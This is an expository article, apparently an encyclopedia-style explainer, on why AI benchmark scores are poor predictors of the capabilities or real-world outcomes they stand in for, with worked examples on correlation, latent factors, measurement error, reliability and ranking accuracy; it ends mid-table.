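# Why a benchmark can be a poor predictor of the capability or task it stands in for

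## Benchmarks used as stand-ins for something else

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, often on a public ranking called a leaderboard. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, in the late 1980s. DARPA had spent years funding ambitious promises about machine translation and computer vision, and it wanted to know whether researchers were making progress. So it set them narrow problems with public data and scored their programs on unseen examples.

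The questions in a benchmark already have answers, so nobody needs a model to solve them. In MNIST, for years a standard test, a program has to identify handwritten digits in small images. Programs now get about 99.87% of them right, and researchers regard the test as solved. People used it to get evidence about methods of image recognition. A test used this way is a proxy benchmark, and a model's result on it is a proxy score, X. What people want to know about is the target, Y.

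If a benchmark's questions are a large random sample from a bigger pool, and nobody has used them to train the models, then a model's score is a good estimate of how it would do on the rest of the pool. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this is ordinary statistical estimation. It doesn't justify conclusions about anything outside the pool, and most of the tasks and capabilities that benchmarks stand in for lie outside it.

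### What people read into a score

Very often the target is a latent capability, most commonly "reasoning", which can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from performance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but a model scores by giving short answers that exactly match the key. Researchers mostly ignore this difference and report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

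How far one can generalize from a benchmark result depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a modest step and easy to check by testing it on those questions. A broader conclusion would be that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. No single test can settle that, because expert reasoning cannot be scored directly and any check must use another proxy.

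The target can also be another benchmark that costs more to run, such as GDPval, which tests models on pieces of paid professional work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) kept 421 model configurations (each one model at one setting of reasoning effort) from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. Only 103 of them had scores on GDPval and on two other benchmarks of practical work. If the cheaper academic tests predicted GDPval well enough, one could fill in the missing scores without running it. Because the target here is a measurable score, such predictions can be checked.

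Benchmarks also stand in for outcomes in real use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some people had help from one of three language models from 2024, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. Users left out symptoms and did not always take up the model's correct suggestions.

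### Measuring how well a proxy predicts

Suppose five models have taken both a cheap test and an expensive one. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Proxy score X | Target score Y | Prediction (half of X) | Y minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 25 | +10 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 25 | 35 | −10 |
| E | 80 | 45 | 40 | +5 |

With X on the horizontal axis and Y on the vertical axis, the five points form a loose band rising to the right. The straight line that fits them best is Y = X/2, and the last column lists its errors. The mean squared error is the average of the squares of these errors, which is 50 here. Squaring makes errors in either direction count and gives large ones more weight.

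Whether 50 is good depends on how one would do without the proxy. Someone who knew only that the average target score was 30, and guessed 30 every time, would have a mean squared error of 100 (the variance of Y). The proxy removes half of that, and this fraction is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of } Y} = 1 - \frac{50}{100} = 0.5$$

The correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the best straight line, R² is r squared, so r here is about 0.71. A correlation of this size leaves half the variance unexplained, though people tend to find it impressive. The typical error falls only from 10 points to about 7 on the target's scale.

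Risk extends the same idea from the five models in the table to a whole population. The risk of a rule f that predicts Y from a proxy score X is its expected squared error, $E[(Y - f(X))^2]$. The rule with the lowest risk predicts, for each X, the average Y among models with that score, and it need not be a straight line. A sample does not give the risk exactly, because a line fitted to five models will usually predict a sixth less accurately.

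All of these quantities are properties of a model population, the set of AI models over which the scores vary. Among only B, C and D in the table, the correlation is −1, so the models that do better on the cheap test do worse on the expensive one, even though the benchmark is the same. This is a toy example, but the meaning of a published correlation also depends on what its data points are. Bean, Payne and colleagues also compared models' marks on medical exam questions with the results people got when using those models, and found the two largely uncorrelated. Their 30 data points were three models on ten scenarios. This is good evidence that marks on exam questions about a topic do not predict where users will run into trouble, but weak evidence on whether a model with higher exam marks helps users more, because the study compared only three models.

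### Latent factors

The theory behind this dates from 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. In another paper that year, he showed that measurement errors make two quantities look less correlated than they are, and he worked out a correction.

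A latent factor model turns the first observation into arithmetic. It assumes that each test-taker has a position on one or more unseen variables, the factors, and that every test score is a weighted sum of those positions plus a remainder. The weight is the test's loading on the factor. Take one factor G, put all scores on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose

$$X = 0.8\,G + \text{remainder}, \qquad Y = 0.7\,G + \text{remainder},$$

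where the remainders have nothing to do with G or with each other. Squaring a loading gives the share of a score's variance that comes from the factor, so G accounts for 64% of the variance in X and 49% in Y. The correlation between the two tests is the product of the loadings, 0.56, and R² is therefore about 0.31. Both tests lean heavily on the same ability and still predict each other rather poorly. Someone who could observe G itself would reach 0.49, which means that X is not sufficient for the target: knowing the latent capability as well would improve the prediction. What sits in the remainders (measurement error, abilities that only one of the tests calls on, plain noise in the target) decides how large the losses are.

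Language models show Spearman's pattern strongly. On the 96 configurations with a full set of scores, Zhu found that all twelve benchmarks correlated positively with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Standard statistical checks indicated a single factor. A factor summarizes correlations, so it can reflect anything that moves many scores together, not necessarily intelligence. Zhu's leading factor also tracks a model's release date, with an R² of about 0.5. Newer models are better at most things at once, for many reasons, and the factor cannot separate those reasons.

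### Order and level

Someone choosing between models needs a benchmark score to show which is better, while someone deciding whether to use a model with patients needs it to show how good the model is. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that much of the disagreement over benchmarks comes from confusing these two needs. Researchers who defend benchmarks see them as a compass that points towards better models, while critics are attacking their use as a certificate that guarantees a model is good enough for some use.

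The table above shows that a benchmark can serve one use well and another poorly. Suppose conditions in the field are harsher than expected and every model scores 10 points lower on the target. The ranking and the correlation of 0.71 stay the same, but predicting Y = X/2 now gives a mean squared error of 150, which is worse than guessing 30 for every model would have given before the drop. Such a shift can't be detected from the correlation, and correcting for it requires some results on the target itself.

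When researchers built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet, models' accuracy dropped but their ranking barely changed. Koyejo treats this as proof only that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are unreliable as absolute measures. Training aimed at the test can spoil the ranking too. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, because of growing contamination, the presence of test material in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new.

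A benchmark used as a stand-in is also least reliable for comparing close competitors, which is where people most want to use it. In the table, three of the ten pairs of models are in the wrong order, and all three are among B, C and D, whose scores lie in the middle. An overall correlation of 0.71 therefore gives little assurance to someone choosing between models like these.

The consequences of error also differ. A development team that misreads a benchmark may waste a training run, and it usually finds out. If a regulator or a hospital mistakenly accepts a score as proof of readiness, the mistake harms the people who later rely on the system. Koyejo adds that a company can run a pilot before it commits, while a regulator often has to decide on evidence gathered beforehand, and developers have a strong incentive to optimise for whatever bar it sets. Regulators therefore depend more on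 the score, because they are less able to check it by trial and error.

### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists and educational testers have long distinguished construct validity from predictive validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure, while predictive validity is the degree to which the score forecasts an outcome. Correlation and R² directly measure predictive validity. Establishing construct validity also requires an argument about what the tasks demand and which other tests the score should agree with.

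A benchmark can predict performance on some tasks without measuring what it is meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a question set meant to measure social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy may well predict how a model does on a logic test, but it is doubtful evidence about bias. This is a problem because it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

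When nearly all scores rise together, almost any test will predict almost any other to some extent, so a specialised benchmark should be judged on whether it adds anything to what general ability already predicts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines this for tests of common sense, using correlations that control for model size, model family and results on other kinds of benchmark. False Beliefs and TRIP had the most consistent links with practical language tasks. Revised versions of older benchmarks mostly ranked models in the same order as the originals and did not predict much better.

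Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and even using real-world tasks could count as evidence. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest cannot easily tell a real difference from chance. Reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern would hold even if they were off by a good deal.

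The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped prepare, also warns governments of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It attributes the gap to contaminated test data, question formats that let models use shortcuts, and laboratory conditions that leave out the complications of real work. The report covers evidence up to December 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it discusses.

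In many of the examples, systems do worse in the field than in the test. In a more troublesome example, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Adjusting the scores to allow for worse performance in the field would not help here, because predictions based only on the score would be nearly the same for both versions.

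## The sources of error when one score predicts a target

The remainders in Spearman's kind of factor model can contain several different things, and these call for different remedies, so it helps to separate them. With X, Y and the shared factor G again on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, write

$$X = aG + S + E, \qquad Y = bG + T + N.$$

Here a and b are the loadings on G. S, the benchmark-specific part, is whatever reliably changes the proxy score but has no bearing on the target, such as skill at answering multiple-choice questions. E is measurement error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* illustrates the difference with surveys of people, where a confusingly worded question is a fault of the item, while a participant's tiredness that day is measurement error.

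On the target's side, T is the target-specific part, an ability the target requires but the benchmark does not, such as getting patients to mention all their symptoms. N is irreducible noise, such as luck in which patients turn up. G, S, E, T and N are uncorrelated with one another.

Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, use nearly the same equations for companies that want to forecast a customer's future spending from clicks and page views. They use a single residual for everything in the outcome that the shared factors don't explain. Separating T from N is useful for benchmarks because a new benchmark could cover T, but no benchmark will ever predict N.

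Suppose the variance of the two scores divides up like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of variance | Proxy score X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shared factor G | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Specific to this test | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Measurement error (X) or irreducible noise (Y) | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The shared portions are realistic. *Quantifying construct validity* reports that Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 language models and found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results.

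### From loadings to risk

Because both scores have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is the average of X times Y. Multiplying out (aG + S + E)(bG + T + N) gives nine products. Eight of them average to zero, since they multiply uncorrelated parts. Only abG² remains, and G² averages 1, so

$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = ab.$$

In the example, a is √0.70, or about 0.84, and b is √0.60, or about 0.77. The correlation is 0.65.

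Now predict Y by multiplying X by some number c. The expected squared error is

$$E[(Y - cX)^2] = 1 - 2c\,ab + c^2,$$

which is smallest when c = ab. The best prediction is therefore abX, and its risk is 1 − a²b². A model one standard deviation above average on the benchmark should land, on average, 0.65 standard deviations above average on the target. The risk is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, compared with 1 without the benchmark.

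To see where the 0.58 comes from, make the same prediction in two steps. Use X to estimate G, then use that estimate to predict Y. The best estimate of G is aX, with a mean squared error of 1 − a². Multiplying it by b gives abX again, so nothing has changed except that the error now comes apart:

$$Y - abX = b\,(G - aX) + T + N.$$

These pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$1 - a^2b^2 = (1 - b^2) + b^2(1 - a^2).$$

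The term 1 − b² is the variance of T and N together. This error would remain even if G were known exactly, so a benchmark that measures G better can't reduce it. The term b²(1 − a²) is the error added by inferring G from an imperfect score. It includes the factor b² because a mistake about G adds to the prediction error only to the extent that the target depends on G. If the target barely depends on G, how well the benchmark measures G makes little difference.

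| Source of error | Calculation | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise in the target | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Target-specific ability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Benchmark-specific part | 0.60 × 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Measurement error in the score | 0.60 × 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 0.58 |

More than two thirds of the risk comes from the target's side. If the target has a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions from X typically miss by about 7.6 points. Someone who knew G perfectly would still miss by 6.3, and someone who also knew each model's target-specific ability would miss by 3.9. Compared with knowing all the relevant capabilities, using the score has an excess risk of 0.58 − 0.15 = 0.43.

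In practice nobody starts out knowing these shares, and the correlation between X and Y reveals only the product ab. A correlation of 0.65 could come from a perfect measure of G and a target that is only 42% shared, or from a mediocre measure of G and a target that consists of nothing else. A third test, Z, that has only G in common with the other two would settle it, because then

$$a^2 = \frac{\text{corr}(X,Y)\;\text{corr}(X,Z)}{\text{corr}(Y,Z)}.$$

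If Z correlates 0.75 with X and 0.70 with Y, this gives the 0.70 in the example. Factor analysis does the same with many tests at once, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to language models to separate what tasks share from what is specific to each. Correlations between different tests can't separate S from E, which requires testing the same models again.

### Why the contributions are not savings

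A perfectly reliable benchmark would lower the risk only to 0.533, not to the 0.52 you would get by subtracting the 0.06 that measurement error contributes. An entry in the table is therefore not necessarily the amount by which removing that source of error would reduce the risk.

This happens because the score's variance shrinks. Without E, X has a variance of 0.90, and G accounts for 0.70/0.90 of it, or about 78%. The risk is then 1 − 0.78 × 0.60 = 0.533, and the correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.68. The weakening of a correlation by measurement error is called attenuation. With a cleaner score, the best prediction gives more weight to the score, including its benchmark-specific part, whose contribution grows from 0.12 to 0.133.

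Removing the benchmark-specific part instead, and keeping the measurement error, would lower the risk to 0.475. Making the two changes separately lowers the risk by 0.047 and 0.105, but making them together lowers it by 0.18, because each has a larger effect once the other has been made.

Adding more questions of the same kind reduces measurement error but not benchmark-specific variance. A benchmark with 0.10 of benchmark-specific variance and 0.20 of measurement error would predict the target exactly as well as the one in the example, because G would still account for 0.70 of its variance. If doubling the number of questions in both benchmarks halved their error variance, the risk would fall to 0.558 for the original and 0.533 for the noisier one, which would then be the better predictor.

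Online companies meet the same trade-off when they choose a quick measure to stand in for a slow one. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, write the correlation between a noisy proxy and the true long-term effect as

$$\frac{\text{correlation without noise}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance}/\text{signal variance}}}.$$

They conclude that the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. It is the measure most closely aligned with the long-term outcome when the experiment is large, and the measure with the least noise when it is small.

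### Choosing between two models

For a choice between two models, the useful number is how often the model with the higher proxy score also does better on the target.

Take two models at random, and call the differences between them D<sub>X</sub> on the proxy and D<sub>Y</sub> on the target. These differences have the same correlation, ρ, as the scores. If X and Y are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of them), then after rescaling

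$$D_Y = \rho\,D_X + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;W,$$

where W is independent of D<sub>X</sub> and has the same spread. Plot every pair of models as a point with coordinates D<sub>X</sub> and W. The cloud of points is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. Points with a positive D<sub>X</sub> fill half of the plane. Points with a positive D<sub>Y</sub> also fill half, but tilted by an angle whose cosine is ρ. The proxy orders a pair wrongly only when the point falls in one of the two wedges between these halves, and the wedges take up a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. The probability of a correct order is therefore

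$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

For a correlation of 0.65, the angle is about 50 degrees out of a possible 180, and the probability is about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

*Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) credits this result to Greiner in 1909, in the form τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here about 0.45. Stretching or squeezing either scale with a strictly increasing transformation doesn't change which model comes first, so measures like τ stay the same, as *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) explains. The formula therefore also holds for scores that don't follow a bell curve, as long as some such transformation would make them jointly normal and ρ is the correlation after that transformation.

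A random pair is often an easy pair, though. With the same correlation of 0.65, the chance of choosing correctly depends on how far apart the two proxy scores are:

| Gap in proxy score (standard deviations) | Chance that the higher scorer is better on the target |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 89% |

Developers use this kind of comparison to decide how to train large models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether small models trained on 25 different collections of text rank in the same order on a benchmark as larger models trained on the same collections. The share of pairs in the same order, which the paper calls "decision accuracy", is Kendall's τ on a different scale. Across benchmarks, the ratio of the spread of the small models' scores to the noise in them correlated 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither spread nor noise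 alone predicted it well. This fits the derivation, in which only shares of variance matter.

The link between the different kinds of correlation also holds up fairly well in real data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the order of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard with their order on an estimated general factor and found a rank correlation of 0.86. For jointly normal scores, that implies a Kendall's τ of about 0.67. They found 0.66, which means the two orders agree on about 83% of pairs. About 90% of models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth on the general factor, but the orders agreed far less at the very top, where only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

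### What the result assumes

The correlation equals ab only if the parts are uncorrelated. If anything besides G moves both scores in the same direction, its covariance is added to ab. This can happen when the same AI judge grades both the benchmark and the target. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Suppose this leniency adds 0.05 to the covariance in the example. The correlation rises to 0.70 and the risk appears to fall from 0.58 to 0.51. But the benchmark is no better a measure of G, and the improvement disappears when someone else grades the target.

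The effect can be large. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) studied an archive of 262 online experiments in which quick measures stood in for a slow one. A standard way of choosing the quick measure seemed to earn a reward of 0.562 when the decision and its payoff came from the same customers, but 0.249 when they came from different customers. Subtracting the shared error doesn't always help. In this archive, it made the ranking of measures worse, because the quick measures with the most shared error also tended to truly track the slow measure.

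Shared error is also hard to detect. One approach is to check AI judges against a trusted reference set, but *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the set share the judges' biases, the check goes wrong with no sign of the error. Hardy and colleagues tried six factor structures on the leaderboard data, and under every one, some questions remained correlated in ways the factors did not explain.

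The derivation also assumes only one shared factor. With two, G and H, the correlation is the sum of two products of loadings, so it depends on how the shared variance in each measure is split between them. Suppose the 0.70 of shared variance in X consists of 0.50 from G and 0.20 from H, and the 0.60 in Y consists of 0.20 from G and 0.40 from H. The totals are unchanged, but the correlation drops to 0.60 and the risk rises to 0.64, because the benchmark depends more on G and the target more on H.

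For current language models, a single factor is a decent approximation. Zhu predicted scores on benchmarks of practical work from the other benchmarks in the set. An average of the others, which is less affected by the quirks and errors of any one test, explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those were less accurate overall. After Zhu adjusted for release date, two pairs of the three factors still correlated at about 0.7, so treating the factors as uncorrelated abilities would also be wrong.

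Without linearity, 1 − a²b² is still the risk of the best straight-line prediction, but some curve may do better. *Quantifying construct validity* gives the example of a modular arithmetic task that smaller language models could not do at all. Accuracy suddenly began to climb once training passed a certain amount of computation. A straight line through such data predicts progress where there is none and then underestimates the climb. One can still put bounds on the lowest possible risk, but the two loadings no longer determine it.

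Finally, the derivation assumes a fixed model population, and it is not obvious what that population should be. *Quantifying construct validity* points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. Many leaderboard entries are also modified copies of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues note, so they are not independent draws. If a buyer looks only at models of similar general ability, so that the variance of G halves while everything else, including the benchmark and the target, stays the same, the correlation in the example falls from 0.65 to 0.48. The chance of ordering a random pair correctly falls from 72% to 66%.

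## Measurement error in the benchmark score

In the worked decomposition, measurement error made up a tenth of the variance in the proxy score. On a real benchmark the share can be much larger or smaller, depending on how many questions it has, how people run it and how much the models differ.

Psychologists who study mental tests usually assume that every test-taker has a true score, which is the average they would get over endless equivalent tests, and that any actual score is the true score plus an error. They also assume that the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the true score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that this last assumption often fails for language models, because the particular wording of a benchmark's questions can systematically raise or lower a model's score.

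### Where the error comes from

More questions average out an error only if each question gets its own independent draw of it.

| Source of error | Example | Do more questions average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of questions | The sample happens to suit one model | Yes |
| Sampled answers | A model answers differently on each run | Yes, and so do repeated runs |
| Prompt wording | One model misreads the instructions | No, if all questions share the instructions |
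| Wrong answer keys | The key marks a correct answer as wrong | No, if new questions come from the same process |
| Test software | A program runs out of memory | No, if all questions run on the same set-up |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, distinguishes two sources of variance in a benchmark score, the choice of questions and the randomness in a model's answers to a given question. Having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the randomness. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success on different questions range evenly from 0 to 1, and randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance. Averaging four answers per question then halves the total variance. Making the model always give its likeliest answer would not reduce the total in this example, because the variance from the choice of questions would grow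 as the randomness disappeared. The model would always get a question right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it previously got it right 40% of the time.

Randomness is a particular problem for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from one run to another. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

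Questions that come in groups also measure a model less precisely than the same number of independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the standard error on DROP was about three times the figure calculated by treating the questions as independent.

Prompt wording can matter more than any of this. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks and compared each model's score on the original wording with its average over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 points. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered one Llama model's score and raised the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model, so it also distorted the comparison between them.

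In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated what happens when people ignore such errors. As the number of questions grows, the usual confidence interval narrows, but the error from the choice of prompt or AI judge stays the same size, so the interval contains the true value less and less often. How much this matters depends on the benchmark. On AILuminate, a safety test scored by AI judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average result, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, about 80% of the variance came from the questions.

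Some changes to a prompt make it a different test. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two results would hide the reversal. Li and Ni average over a setting only if the published result doesn't mention it and any other value would have been equally acceptable. Researchers report the number of examples, so Li and Ni analyse each number separately. They treat the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options as noise.

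Errors in answer keys tend to persist because benchmark makers rarely recheck the keys after release and often build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces these errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes in the source data and questions too ambiguous to have a single right answer. One sign of an error is that stronger models are marked wrong on the question more often than weaker ones.

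An agent's benchmark score depends partly on the computer it runs on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six settings for memory and processing power, from strict limits to none. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the model could succeed with approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. The equivalent difference on SWE-bench was 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set resource limits in version 4.0, and agents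 ran into fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

An error that affects every model equally changes their scores but not their ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the new ranking of 19 agents correlated at 0.958 with the old one. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports larger changes in ranking on five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, after faulty tasks were removed. The difference may be partly due to removing tasks instead of fixing them, because a shorter test is noisier.

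### From standard error to reliability

If a model has a probability p of answering each question correctly, the variance of one answer (scored 0 or 1) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.16/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points above and below the score.

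Whether that is a lot depends on how much the models differ. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between models. Suppose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and therefore a variance of 9. The error variance is 3.2, so

$$\text{rel}(X) = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of actual scores}} = \frac{9}{9 + 3.2} \approx 0.74.$$

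A reliability of 0.9 would take 1,600 questions. Among models that differ less, the same benchmark is less reliable.

This calculation assumes that each model gets its own random set of questions. In practice the models usually get the same ones, and an easy set helps them all. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one score. With separate sets of questions, it would be twice as large. Sharing questions therefore halves the error variance that matters for comparisons, to 1.6 in the example, and raises the reliability to 0.85. But the binomial formula also leaves out error from prompts and software. If this error differs from model to model with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliability falls to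 0.70.

Published leaderboards rarely contain enough information to calculate reliability. Hardy and colleagues divided up the variance in scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor who submitted the model | 9% |
| Model architecture | 4% |
| Type of deployment or tuning | 2% |
| Combinations of these | 27% |
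| Remainder | 15% |

A benchmark's difficulty is the same for all models, so it doesn't affect comparisons within that benchmark. When difficulty is excluded, the residual makes up about 26% of the variance. Some of the residual is measurement error and some reflects real strengths of particular models on particular benchmarks, but the two can't be separated with only one score for each model on each benchmark. The contributor's share isn't all error either, because contributors use different training data, computing power and tuning methods, which can make their models better or worse. Hardy and colleagues consider this variance to be noise only for someone who wants to know what a model's architecture contributes.

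### Attenuation and its correction

Let X* and Y* be the true scores on the proxy and the target. If the errors in X and Y are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance:

$$\text{cov}(X, Y) = \text{cov}(X^*, Y^*).$$

They do add to the variances. The variance of X is the variance of X* divided by rel(X), so the standard deviation is larger by a factor of 1/√rel(X), and the same goes for Y. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives Spearman's formula:

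$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = \text{corr}(X^*, Y^*)\,\sqrt{\text{rel}(X)\,\text{rel}(Y)}.$$

If the true correlation between the proxy and the target is 0.80, and reliability is 0.74 for the proxy and 0.90 for the target, the observed correlation would be about 0.65. Dividing 0.65 by √(0.74 × 0.90) recovers the 0.80.

The correction can go badly wrong when the reliabilities are estimates. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how difficult an image is for a program to learn, each averaged over two training runs. They calculated a separate correlation for each of the 100 classes in a standard image collection, with about 500 images per class. In 70 classes the "corrected" correlation was greater than 1 or less than −1, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Li and Ni prove that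 using separate runs to estimate the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve this.

They recommend correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, so that the correction is more likely to be too small than too large. Otherwise, they recommend reporting the uncorrected correlation and labeling it as uncorrected. In their simulations with 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, the rule allowed no correction 87% of the time. With 500 units it usually allowed one, and the mean squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.048.

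The errors must also average out to zero and be independent between the two measures. A significance test on the reliabilities doesn't check either condition. When Li and Ni took both measures from the same training run, the errors had a correlation of 0.28. They estimate from a simulation that an error correlation of about this size inflates the corrected correlation by 0.15. When they took the measures from different runs, the correction raised the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. For benchmarks with reliabilities around 0.74, the correction is unlikely to involve dividing by a number close to zero. Shared error is the greater danger, for example when the same AI judge grades both tests.

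A correlation corrected for measurement error estimates how closely the true scores are related, so it suits a claim about capabilities. But it overstates how well the observed scores predict the target.

### Predicting with noisy scores

Measurement error also flattens the line that best predicts Y from X. The slope of that line is the covariance divided by the variance of X. Since error leaves the covariance alone and increases the variance,

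$$\text{slope on } X = \frac{\text{cov}(X^*, Y)}{\text{var}(X^*)} \times \frac{\text{var}(X^*)}{\text{var}(X)} = \text{slope on } X^* \times \text{rel}(X).$$

Noise in the target makes the slope harder to estimate but doesn't change it on average.

The flatter slope is the right one for predicting the target from actual scores, although it is a biased estimate of how the target depends on true scores. Suppose the target is a model's accuracy on the whole pool that the 500 questions came from. The slope is 1 on the true score and 0.74 on the actual score. If the average score is 80%, a model that scores 86% probably had some luck, and the best prediction of its accuracy on the pool is 84.4%. Raising the slope to 1 to correct the bias would change that prediction to 86% and increase the mean squared error over many models from 2.4 to 3.2.

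The flatter slope is right only for scores with the same reliability as the ones used to fit it. If the next models take a test of a different length, the old line no longer fits:

| Questions in the new test | Reliability | Best prediction for a score of 86% | Lowest mean squared error | Error with the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 82.2% | 5.8 | 9.3 |
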